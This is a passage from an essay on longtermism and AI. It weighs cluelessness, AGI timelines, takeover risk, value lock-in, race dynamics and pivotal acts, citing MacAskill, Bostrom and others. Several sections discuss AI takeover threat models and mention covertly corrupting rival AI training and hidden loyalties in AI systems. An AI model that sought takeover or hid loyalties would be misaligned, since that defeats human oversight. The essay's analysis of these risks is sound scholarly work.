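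A reader of the forum version of *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* also objected that real outcomes are lumpier than the model allows. People might stay on Earth for a billion years, settle one galaxy or settle many, and these futures could differ in scale by many powers of ten. Someone who couldn't affect whether the future was mostly great might still affect which lesser future came about.

### Whether anyone knows which changes are good

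The ability to influence the long-run future is no use to someone who can't tell better changes from worse ones. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless version of this problem from a serious one.

Helping an old woman across the road can change which children other people conceive, and one of those children might become a dictator. But not helping her might just as easily lead to a dictator, and the same is true of any other harm we imagine might follow from helping. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so a person can ignore them. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

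Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to expect one action to have better unforeseen effects than another, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. One example is a charity that distributes bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, probably for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect could outweigh the direct benefit to the children. Because these arguments aren't symmetrical, nobody can simply assume they cancel out.

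Efforts to shape AI-run institutions fit this description closely. Suppose a campaign would make a country's AI-enforced constitution harder to amend. The campaign protects 10 units of value if the constitution is good, but does 15 units of harm if the constitution contains a serious mistake, because it makes the mistake last. Its expected value is positive only if the constitution has more than a 60% chance of being good. An observer who thinks the evidence supports any figure from 50% to 70% can't tell whether the expected value is positive or negative.

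Greaves tentatively suggests representing such a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of one. The right choice then depends on the rule for using the set. A liberal rule permits any action unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so it permits both running the campaign and leaving the constitution alone. A restrictive rule forbids an action if any alternative is better on at least one of the probabilities, so it forbids both. Someone could instead pick a single best guess, say 62%, and run the campaign. Greaves allows that this may be right, in which case the discomfort people feel about such choices has no rational basis.

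Greaves later proposed choosing actions mainly for their long-term effects. In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, the philosopher Simon Friederich (2025) argues that choosing this way can make complex cluelessness worse. He distinguishes sensitive causes, which produce their effects only if countless other details are just right, from insensitive causes, which produce them under many conditions. Helping the old woman is a sensitive cause of a particular child's birth, while smoking is a fairly insensitive cause of cancer. Simple cluelessness usually involves sensitive causes, and complex cluelessness insensitive ones.

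For AI to make someone's influence last, their actions must push the future in a consistent direction despite everything that happens later, which makes those actions insensitive causes. But the unforeseen effects of such actions also tend to be systematic, so we can't ignore them on the assumption that they cancel out, as we can with everyday actions. Friederich concludes that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are prone to backfire.

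Anthony DiGiovanni goes further and argues that people are unaware of so many possible consequences of their actions, or understand them so coarsely, that they have no impartial reason to prefer one action to another. The forum essay *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) replies that it is unclear where trust in a best guess should stop. People trust their best guesses about some problems they understand imperfectly, and DiGiovanni thinks this trust should stop somewhere before the problem of doing the most good for everyone.

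This reply doesn't show that best guesses about the far future are trustworthy, because there can be a limit to how far ahead people can predict even if that limit is blurred. But it does challenge anyone who relies on judgement about a country's politics in ten years and dismisses all judgement about its politics in fifty. The argument from lasting institutions may help, because it replaces a forecast about a million years with a forecast about the next few decades and a claim that little will change afterwards. People still have to judge whether the institution's values are good, and a shorter forecast doesn't make that easier.

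### Whether the same doubt applies to preventing AI takeover

Many people who doubt that anyone can improve the long-run future still want to prevent AI takeover for its sake. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that opposing takeover for this reason requires judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason why people could justifiably make that judgement but not judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China.

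A sceptic could object that human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble a future run by AI. MacAskill replies that human futures probably still differ dramatically in value.

His argument shows that both judgements are of the same kind, but people can be more confident of one than of the other. If two outcomes differ in value by D and someone has probability q of picking the better one, moving the world from the outcome they think is worse to the one they think is better gains (2q − 1)D on average. The gain is 0.6D for someone 80% confident that an AI civilisation would be worse, and 0.2D for someone 60% confident about the two countries, which is a third as much if D is the same. Preventing takeover also protects people alive today, which is a good reason to do it even for someone clueless about everything after this century.

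Survival work has a related problem. *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026), a companion to *Better Futures*, points out that a world in which someone has just prevented a catastrophe is probably dangerous and badly run. Suppose there are equal chances that the world is well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average the future is worth 10%. But if a catastrophe would have happened without someone's help, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the future they have saved is worth only 1.9% on average. On these figures, preventing the catastrophe does about a fifth as much good as it first seemed to. The figures are invented, and MacAskill notes that the opposite could also happen, since very efficient AI algorithms, if they exist, might make takeover more likely and a surviving future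 more valuable.

### Whether small actors count for anything

States and AI companies have more money than charities, and they control the armies, laws and computers that a lasting order would need. But MacAskill thinks work on better futures is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, which roughly offsets the lower tractability he estimates for it.

He expects the neglect to continue because many people have a personal interest in survival, while very few have a comparable interest in how a future civilisation divides up the resources of other star systems. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. At that value, Americans should be willing to spend more than $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. They spend far less than this, but may spend more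 as the dangers become obvious.

A small contribution can be valuable in a neglected field. If progress grows with the logarithm of total spending, $1 million added to a field that has already spent $1 million achieves about 700 times as much as the same sum added to an equally promising field that has spent $1 billion. This calculation assumes that nobody is working against the cause, so it doesn't apply to a charity whose opponents have $1 billion. MacAskill expects some opposition. For example, people might deny AI systems any welfare rights out of self-interest, even if granting them would be right.

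He hopes that small groups can get sensible rules adopted while few people care about the subject. That may work for resources beyond the Solar System, but states are likely to take more interest once they can reach those resources, and they may then abandon an agreement they gave up nothing to sign. In Tarsney's terms, powerful latecomers are a source of cancelling events. A small group's early success is more likely to last if it shapes what the powerful want, or the AI systems they rely on, than if it only gets them to sign an agreement.

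MacAskill finds the history of AI safety the most persuasive evidence on this question. When the field was young, he doubted that anyone could make progress, and two small institutes were almost the only places to work or donate. There are now dozens of organisations. He proposes starting with early versions of the later problems, such as what values to give today's AI systems and who should own the minerals in asteroids, much as safety researchers practised on weak models.

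This is good evidence that a small group can build a field and attract money and talent. It is much weaker evidence that the group can improve the long-run future, because the outcome AI safety research aims for hasn't arrived yet. It is also a single success, picked after the fact, and other small movements with large ambitions have failed.

### How much depends on when AGI arrives

People who expect AGI soon sometimes argue that their work matters most if AGI does arrive soon, because few others will have prepared and the risk of takeover will be higher. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, argues that this considers only half of what determines leverage, meaning the expected impact of someone's work if AI arrives at a particular time. The note compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research and development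 by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

They separate the gain from survival from the gain from a better trajectory, as *Beyond Existential Risk* does, but here survival means only avoiding AI takeover. If s is the chance of avoiding takeover and v the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, the two gains are

$$\text{takeover impact}=\Delta s\times v \qquad \text{trajectory impact}=s\times\Delta v$$

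Reducing the risk of takeover is therefore worth more if the future would go well without a takeover, and improving the trajectory is worth more if a takeover is unlikely.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated v for every date by guessing the chance of clearing each of four hurdles, conditional on clearing the earlier ones, and multiplying the four chances.

| Estimate, if AI does not take over | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
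|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything is avoided | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

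They conclude that a future without takeover is worth about 30–50% more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027, and 55–90% more than if it is 2045. An early date gives a small group a better chance of seizing power during a sudden burst of progress. A late date makes China more likely to lead, and both think extreme concentration of power is much more likely under Chinese dominance than under American dominance.

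A researcher would need to cut takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 world to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 world. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in a year or two, whereas later they might be able to hire almost unlimited numbers of AI researchers.

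The percentages don't measure how easily anyone could improve the trajectory. The paper argues separately, without giving figures, that trajectory work has the most leverage if AGI is ten or more years away. Its reasoning is that takeover would be less likely at later dates, since there would be more safety research and probably a slower transition. It reaches no conclusion on whether people could do more or less to raise v at later dates. Knowledge and money would grow. If the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, kept growing at its past rate of 10–25% a year, its resources would be about 6 to 56 times larger in 2045 than in 2027. But the safety researchers who now have friends and colleagues inside the leading AI companies could lose that access if governments took over the projects or China took the lead.

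This last uncertainty could easily reverse the finding. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% for an early date and 90% for a late one, the same improvement in the trajectory would be worth 1.5 times as much at the late date. But if lost access cut the achievable improvement by more than a third, the early date would have higher leverage.

The figures for v are not much firmer. Taylor calls her numbers for three of the four hurdles "illegible guesses", and both authors say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. Their estimates of the absolute value of a 2035 future also differ by a factor of four, mostly because MacAskill thinks good enough values are much rarer than Taylor does. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, and correcting this would lower the upper figure of 90% to about 75%. Both authors favour 2035, but they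 are colleagues who used the same model and discussed the same considerations, so their agreement adds little evidence. The part they consider most important, their formula for combining the two kinds of impact, is sound whatever the inputs.

The forecasts of late 2026 make the ten-year case look less likely than it did in January. Hassabis and Legg both expect some form of AGI within about three years, though Ord's median date for transformative AI is still more than ten years away. None of these forecasts is for fully automated AI research, so they aren't exactly comparable to the note's three dates.

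Leverage also has to be multiplied by the probability of the date. If someone gives the 2027 world a 50% chance and the 2045 world a 15% chance, work aimed at 2045 needs more than three times the leverage to be the better choice. A rise in the chance of avoiding takeover from 60% to 90% multiplies leverage by only 1.5. People would also have to be able to improve the trajectory more than twice as much in the later world, and nobody has shown that they could.

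Some projects can't produce results early, however much funding they get. Getting students interested in the governance of space will achieve nothing by the end of 2027, so its value comes entirely from the later dates, however unlikely they are. Helping a company decide this year what values to give its models could matter at all three dates. MacAskill says in *Supplement* that work in the most neglected areas looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away, but on Hassabis's forecast it may arrive sooner.

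## The dangers of trying to steer the long-run future through AI

An attempt to improve the long-run future is mostly wasted effort if its effect fades, but if the effect lasts and turns out to be bad, everyone who lives afterwards may suffer from it. An attempt can also do harm before it succeeds, because rivals who hear about it may rush to succeed first, or attack.

### A government with nobody outside it

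Bostrom expects a singleton to form eventually and thinks a good one would solve serious problems, but he warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". A singleton would have no neighbours to help correct it. When one state among many goes bad, its people can move to neighbouring states, whose inventions eventually reach it and whose success gives its reformers something to copy. Those neighbours may also overtake it or invade.

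East Germany lost about three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands more East Germans left, and East Germany's Communist Party lost power within months. People living under a world government with the same faults would have no other country to escape to or compare it with.

Having many governments doesn't help much by itself. Suppose any government has a 10% chance of becoming permanently terrible. A single world government then has a 10% chance of ruining everyone's future. If ten governments each ruled a tenth of humanity, on average one would become terrible and ruin the future of the people it ruled, so the expected loss is still 10%. Separation reduces the expected loss only if the good states can rescue the bad ones. If they rescued half of them, the loss would fall to 5%. If terrible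 states tended to conquer good ones instead, separation could make things worse.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies, so that people could still compare them and move between them. But a singleton that had gone bad would have little reason to keep this variety. The founders would need to protect it in advance, perhaps by building military AI that refused any order to close a region's borders.

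Avoiding a singleton has dangers too. Bostrom argues that without one, settlers might use up the resources of space in a race to claim them, or one state might gain a decisive lead and impose its will on the rest. A singleton formed before that happened might share the benefits more equally than the dominant state would.

### Mistakes that founders can't see

Well-meaning founders could still make a moral mistake permanent. For most of history, powerful people saw little wrong with slavery. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill credits much of Britain's turn against slavery to a small group of Quakers, especially Benjamin Lay, whom his contemporaries regarded as an eccentric. Schliesser (2022) objects in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that this account neglects force. It barely discusses the Haitian revolution, in which enslaved people overthrew their owners, and he doesn't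 recall any mention of the American Civil War.

An AI-run institution could have blocked both routes to abolition. If it had shielded its officials from unsettling arguments, they would never have heard Lay. If its army had consisted of AI systems loyal to slave owners, revolts would have failed. Schliesser also points out that many cultures did without slavery and that the early Stoics arguably opposed it. Good arguments and examples can therefore exist for a very long time before powerful people act on them, and a society may fix its values during that time.

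Founders who are confident in each of their moral principles can still be likely to get at least one wrong. Suppose they write ten principles into an AI-enforced constitution, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 35%. The founders can't remove the mistakes, because they don't know which principles are wrong.

Leaving everything open also has risks. A permanent ban on slavery fixes a value, and few people would want later generations to be free to repeal it. Founders could try to make permanent only what people need to correct other mistakes. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) argues that longtermists should be liberals, particularly when they are uncertain about facts and morality, and should care about how much freedom people will have in the far future.

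This would leave fewer things to get wrong, but founders would still have to decide whose freedom counts. A constitution that protected "all persons" would need a rule about whether AI systems were persons. If most future minds are AI systems, a mistake in that rule could be worse than all other mistakes combined.

### Acting without anyone's consent

Even if founders chose the right values, they might have no right to impose them. Schliesser complains that MacAskill and his movement have "claimed for themselves the authority to act as humanity's legislators" without anyone's consent. He describes value lock-in as generally the project of "team evil", because most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values came from conquest. He thinks this history should have made MacAskill more worried about the authority he was assuming.

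In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make a related criticism of the study of existential risk, a field in which they both worked. They argue that its most influential ideas combine three uncommon views: strong longtermism; total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being; and transhumanism, which values changing humans into something more capable. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 members of a transhumanist association surveyed in 2007, 90% were men. Much of the field's money also comes from a few billionaires.

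Such views can affect what people try to prevent. Cremer and Kemp read Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe as including both extinction in a nuclear war next year and a future in which humans live sustainably and equally for a billion years without major technological progress. Many people would consider the second future a success, and a group that used AI to prevent it would be overruling them.

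Cremer and Kemp also fear that talk of extinction will help governments justify emergency powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bostrom has discussed a much more extreme measure, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop anyone about to destroy civilisation. Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends, even though courts and voters can take them away. Courts and voters would find those powers much harder to remove if AI systems enforced them and the government no longer depended on its citizens.

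A longtermist can reply that people who don't exist yet can't consent. If a hundred trillion people will live, even a unanimous vote of today's eight billion would include only 0.008% of them. Majorities also make moral mistakes, as they did about slavery when abolitionists were a small minority. Cremer and Kemp would still prefer a deliberative assembly of ordinary citizens to a few self-chosen experts. They cite theoretical work and computer models in which diverse groups judged more accurately than groups of similar people who were individually better judges.

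An assembly of living people can't speak for future generations, but it would at least prevent a small group from treating its own values as everyone's. How much this matters depends on what the group is doing. Schliesser's charge is weak against someone who writes a book, because readers can reject the book, but much stronger against MacAskill's hope that small groups can get rules for distant resources adopted while few people care about the subject. Nobody would object to those rules because nobody would be paying attention, so the lack of objection wouldn't show consent.

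### Hurrying to be first

If whoever builds AGI first will decide the long-run future, each competitor has a strong reason to hurry. Suppose two countries are building it. Each values a future it shapes at 100, and a catastrophe in which everyone loses control of the AI at 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the risk of catastrophe is 1%. If only one hurries, it has a 90% chance of finishing first, and the risk is 10%. If both hurry, their chances are even again, and the risk is 20%. The table shows how one country's expected value depends on the value it places on a future shaped by its rival.

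| What the two countries do | If the rival's future is worth 20 | If the rival's future is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 59.4 | 89.1 |
| This country hurries and its rival is careful | 82.8 | 88.2 |
| This country is careful and its rival hurries | 25.2 | 73.8 |
| Both hurry | 48 | 72 |

If each country values a future in which its rival wins at 20, each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been careful. If they value that future at 80, each does better by being careful whatever the other does. Persuading leaders that the winner will control the future for millions of years could therefore start a race they would otherwise have avoided. A credible promise that the loser would keep its territory and share the benefits could help prevent one.

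In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare this pressure to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that defeat would be worse than risking nuclear war. They think officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. In the example above, a leader who was otherwise certain to lose and valued the rival's future at 20 would accept any risk of catastrophe below 80%. By contrast, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

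A country that expects to lose may also attack. After the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar reactions to a government project to monopolise superintelligence. Rivals could easily find the project's data centres by satellite, and they would have reason to fear both its failure and its success.

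They think the threat of sabotage could also discourage the race, a form of deterrence they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A country that saw a rival trying to gain a monopoly could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, openly attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Building the data centres underground could take three to five times as long and still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff. If every country expected this response, none would gain much by hurrying.

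Deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects is a serious reply to the argument that a race is inevitable, but it requires states to notice a dangerous project in time and distinguish it from ordinary AI work. A mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, clear warnings about what would provoke each response, and building data centres far from cities. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

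AI companies describe a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. The petition said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped with the wording.

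Anthropic had already argued in June that a pause by one company would mainly change which company led, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). It said a real pause would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as warning that the methods for checking earlier arms treaties took decades to build. Mistrust is another obstacle. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's proposal as part of a broader company strategy, and a rival that shares this view may see even a call to slow down as an attempt to gain an advantage.

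### When the most optimistic person decides

Even people who all want to help everyone can act too soon. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases in which any member of a group can act for all of them. If the members judge independently, the most optimistic one decides, and that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", brought them, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

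Suppose four AI companies could each put into effect a permanent rule for the whole world. The rule's true value is −1, but each company's estimate contains a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each company then has a probability p of about 16% of wrongly thinking that the rule is good. If N companies decide independently, the probability that at least one puts it into effect is

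$$1-(1-p)^N$$

which is about 50% for four companies and 82% for ten. None of them is selfish, and none is biased towards acting.

The companies could reduce this risk without talking to one another by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if rules like this are equally likely to be good or bad, and their values vary about as much as the errors in the estimates, each of four companies should act only if its estimate is above 1. This lowers the chance that one of them puts the bad rule into effect from 50% to 9%, while the chance that somebody acts on a rule with a true value of +1 falls only from nearly 100% to 94%. A majority vote would also help, because it depends on the middle estimates instead of the highest one.

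One member can also wrongly block something good. If four countries must all agree to a pause whose true value is +1, and their estimates have the same spread of errors, there is an even chance that at least one will refuse. The reasons for a company not to act alone are therefore also reasons for a government not to veto a treaty alone.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, replies that the historical record does not clearly support conformity, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought this would be wrong. They suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Even if defiance has done more good than harm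 so far, other people could usually respond to it, and they would lose that chance if someone acting alone made a rule permanent.

### Planning a single decisive act

Some people concerned about AI have proposed that the first group to build safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. They call this a "pivotal act". It might involve hacking into competitors' computers, destroying their chips with tiny robots, or threatening to do so. They argue that one careful project can't keep the world safe if careless projects continue.

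The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. A company planning one would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Those people would struggle to cooperate with outsiders, and eventually with one another. Staff who left would tell competitors what the company intended, who would then hurry and take more risks. If the company did build a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

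A company's plan to steer the long-run future through AI can increase risk even if the company never gets to carry it out. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of carrying out the plan, which would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.75 points. If competitors' fear of the plan raises the risk by one point, the expected net effect is a 0.25-point increase in risk.

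Critch agrees that humanity should have ways to disable dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't think AI companies should be the ones planning to build them. A company could instead show governments and other outsiders what its systems can do, and help them regulate AI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he recommends many smaller acts by many people and institutions over one enormous act.

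Critch's critics doubt that this would be enough. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* objected that Critch hadn't shown that the problems of acting alone were worse than the difficulty of getting all the major governments to cooperate. Critch replied that the commenter was still judging only the act and ignoring the fear that the plan would cause beforehand. Supporters of a decisive act therefore have to count the harm their plan does in all the cases where their side doesn't win, though this doesn't settle which approach is more likely to succeed.

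### Who ends up with the power

The people most eager to control the future may be the least suited to do so. Suppose 10% of capable leaders would abuse unlimited power, and that these potential abusers are five times as likely as the others to seek it. If everyone who seeks power has the same chance of success, 36% of those who gain it would abuse it. If potential abusers are also twice as likely to succeed, the share rises to 53%. These numbers are illustrative, but the share rises whenever potential abusers are more likely than others to seek power or to win it.

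Selection also affects organisations whose founders were not ruthless. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the danger of a German atomic bomb and underestimated the chance that the United States would use its own offensively. When people with doubts leave, those who remain are on average more committed to finishing. Bostrom and colleagues point out a similar problem with letting only people able to carry out a project vote on it, which excludes everyone who thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A vote among AGI companies on whether to build AGI would have this bias.

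Rules can counteract some of this selection. A country can divide power among several offices, limit their terms, or fill some of them by lottery so that ambition doesn't help. But people have to establish these rules before a ruthless person is in charge. Telling good people to avoid power would make the selection worse, since it would leave more positions to everyone else.

### If careful people hold back, others will decide

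Someone has to choose what the first AGI values and whom it obeys, so careful people who refuse to take part leave the choice to people who see fewer dangers or care less about them. The dangers already described can even be reasons to act, because a careless group would be more likely to make a moral mistake permanent and would have no better claim to humanity's consent. If a ruler is about to gain permanent control, people who could prevent it but refuse to use power share some responsibility for the result.

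Rotblat's earlier career shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms might cause an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he told colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project. His decision was reasonable if Germany was likely to get a bomb first, but it helped to create a weapon that remained after the threat of a German bomb had ended.

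The evidence that others will go ahead is stronger for AGI than it was for Germany's bomb, since several companies in two countries already build advanced AI openly. It may still be possible to stop them. Cremer and Kemp argue that people who study existential risk too readily assume that dangerous technology is inevitable. The United States used weather modification in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 treaty against hostile uses seems to have curtailed further research. American microbiologists also paused research on recombinant DNA from 1974 until a conference the next year produced safety guidelines. These cases show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely with AGI, because both technologies offered much smaller advantages than AGI might.

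Even if AGI is inevitable, adding a careful competitor reduces the risk of catastrophe only if its chance of beating riskier companies lowers the risk more than the extra competition raises it. Suppose four equally matched companies would each run a 20% risk of catastrophe if they finished first. A careful fifth company, whose own risk would be 10%, would have a one-in-four chance of finishing first if it joined. If nothing else changed, the overall risk would fall from 20% to 17.5%. But if its arrival made everyone hurry and added 3 percentage points to each company's risk, including its own, the overall risk would rise to 20.5%.

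According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (2026), Anthropic's founders bet that a safety-minded company could get its rivals to improve their safety practices. Dubach writes that they also believed powerful AI was coming whether or not such companies helped to build it. Rivals have since adopted similar safety frameworks, but Dubach notes that pressure from regulators could also explain this. Even if Anthropic did improve its rivals' safety practices, judging the bet requires comparing that benefit with how much competition from Anthropic sped up their AI development.

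According to the website Live in the Future, Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop development if its models outpaced its safety measures, then replaced that promise with nonbinding goals in February 2026. It argued that stopping alone would give the lead to less careful competitors. That may be true, but any competitor that considers itself the careful one can use the same argument to keep going. If five companies each believe their own AI would be the safest, at least four must be wrong. The argument is a much stronger reason for the companies to agree to slow down together than for each of them to go faster.

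The reply also supports some actions more than others. Sharing safety research, or finding ways to check AI systems for hidden loyalties, reduces the danger no matter who builds AGI first. Building a competing AGI is harder to justify because it may intensify the race, and making one's own values permanent is harder still. A liberal government's fear of a fascist takeover gives it a reason to prevent the takeover, but not to stop its own successors from changing their minds.

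If a government or company says it is competing to build advanced AI only because others are, one way to judge its sincerity is to ask what would make it stop. If it is sincere, it should accept a joint halt that it can verify, and help develop the means of verification. If it would continue anyway, it wants the lead for some other reason. Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb, and he left when he stopped believing in that threat.

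## Keeping options open or making binding agreements early

People who fear making a mistake permanent could try to delay every irreversible choice until humanity knows more. But some good agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with power. Forethought has published arguments both for delaying irreversible choices and for making binding agreements early.

### The long reflection and viatopia

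The best-known proposal for delay is the long reflection, a long, safe period of debate about values before any irreversible choice. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early descriptions of it. In one, MacAskill imagines 10 billion people spending 10,000 years working out what is valuable, after reducing the risk of extinction almost to zero. For a civilisation that might last a billion years, this is like a person who lives to 80 spending seven hours choosing a career. People would postpone settling other stars. AI systems would supply arguments, but humans would make the final judgements, at least at first. MacAskill thought it reckless to tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it.

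Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objected to using the idea to argue that people need only prevent extinction and can leave everything else to wiser descendants. He argued that if wise and altruistic people control the future, they will avoid most of the worst outcomes anyway. The greater danger is that such people never gain control, and survival alone doesn't prevent that.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), by MacAskill, treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim. A viatopia is a society well placed to reach a future close to the best possible one, even though it isn't yet ideal and even if nobody knows what that future would look like. MacAskill compares it to the higher ground that lost walkers should climb before choosing a route. He rejects designing an ideal society now, because past utopias look appalling to later generations. He also thinks fixing urgent problems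 one at a time isn't enough, since that gives no way to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down for safety.

When an 80,000 Hours interviewer asked whether the idea was vacuous, MacAskill called it a framework for organising thought, but said it does exclude some policies, such as building an AI to pursue one's favourite moral theory. The definition alone isn't enough to identify which societies qualify, so MacAskill offers a provisional list of features, including low catastrophic risk and good collective debate. Two of the features are in tension, because he wants many futures to remain possible but also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn.

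### Measures that buy time

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes practical ways to keep options open, though he expects many of his ideas to be misguided or even harmful. To prevent autocracy, he suggests giving citizens superintelligent advisers and building communication tools that AI censors can't easily block. America's allies could also make more of the world's advanced chips, so that no single country controls everything needed to build AGI.

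He would also like the transition to be slower. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten the people now in power, so he thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would want to avoid growth that fast. They could limit how many chips or power stations each country builds every year, which would be easier to check than a limit on software research.

A badly designed pause could backfire. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill criticises pauses that stop companies from training new models but let them keep buying chips. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, developers would have four times as many after a two-year pause, and anyone who broke the pause could then advance much faster than before.

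He also proposes that major new laws and institutions expire on a set date unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later and took four years to conclude. The interim terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

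Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends the same approach for an international AGI project. It argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, and that people could design a better one later with AI's help.

### A space treaty that expires

Resources in space are well suited to a temporary agreement. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed much of it could turn a brief lead in AI into permanent dominance. If the United States and China signed a treaty in 2027 that banned all claims beyond Earth's orbit for 20 years, each would give up little that it could use soon, and people in 2047 should understand the choice better.

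It is hard to decide how to measure the treaty's 20-year term. If technology advanced ten times as fast as now, the treaty would have to survive 200 years' worth of change at today's pace. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers had done a certain amount of work. But computing might grow so quickly that the law expired before human legislators had debated a replacement. He also suggests "if... then" rules, which might take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

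The end date could also lead countries to break the treaty early. If claims became legal on 1 January 2047, each country would want spacecraft ready to launch that day. A country that expected its rival to start preparing in 2045 might break the treaty in 2044, and its rival might anticipate this and break it even earlier.

The treaty could avoid a scramble by keeping the ban in force until both countries agreed on new rules. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty works somewhat like this, as it has no end date but allows a review after 30 years. Under such a rule, though, either country could make the ban permanent by refusing every proposal. The drafters would have to decide which they feared more, a scramble or a permanent ban.

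### The lock-in paradox

Even a temporary ban needs rules that nobody can change before it ends. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in paradox" for the general problem that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His example of doing this well is the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. About 40 people debated for three months and, instead of giving one family absolute power, fixed procedures that left later generations free to argue and experiment.

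That constitution also shows how much an end date can matter. It prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and no amendment could change this. Congress banned these imports as soon as the protection ended. The rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent has no end date, and it still applies although the largest state now has more than 60 times as many people as the smallest.

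### Whether the guardian would step down

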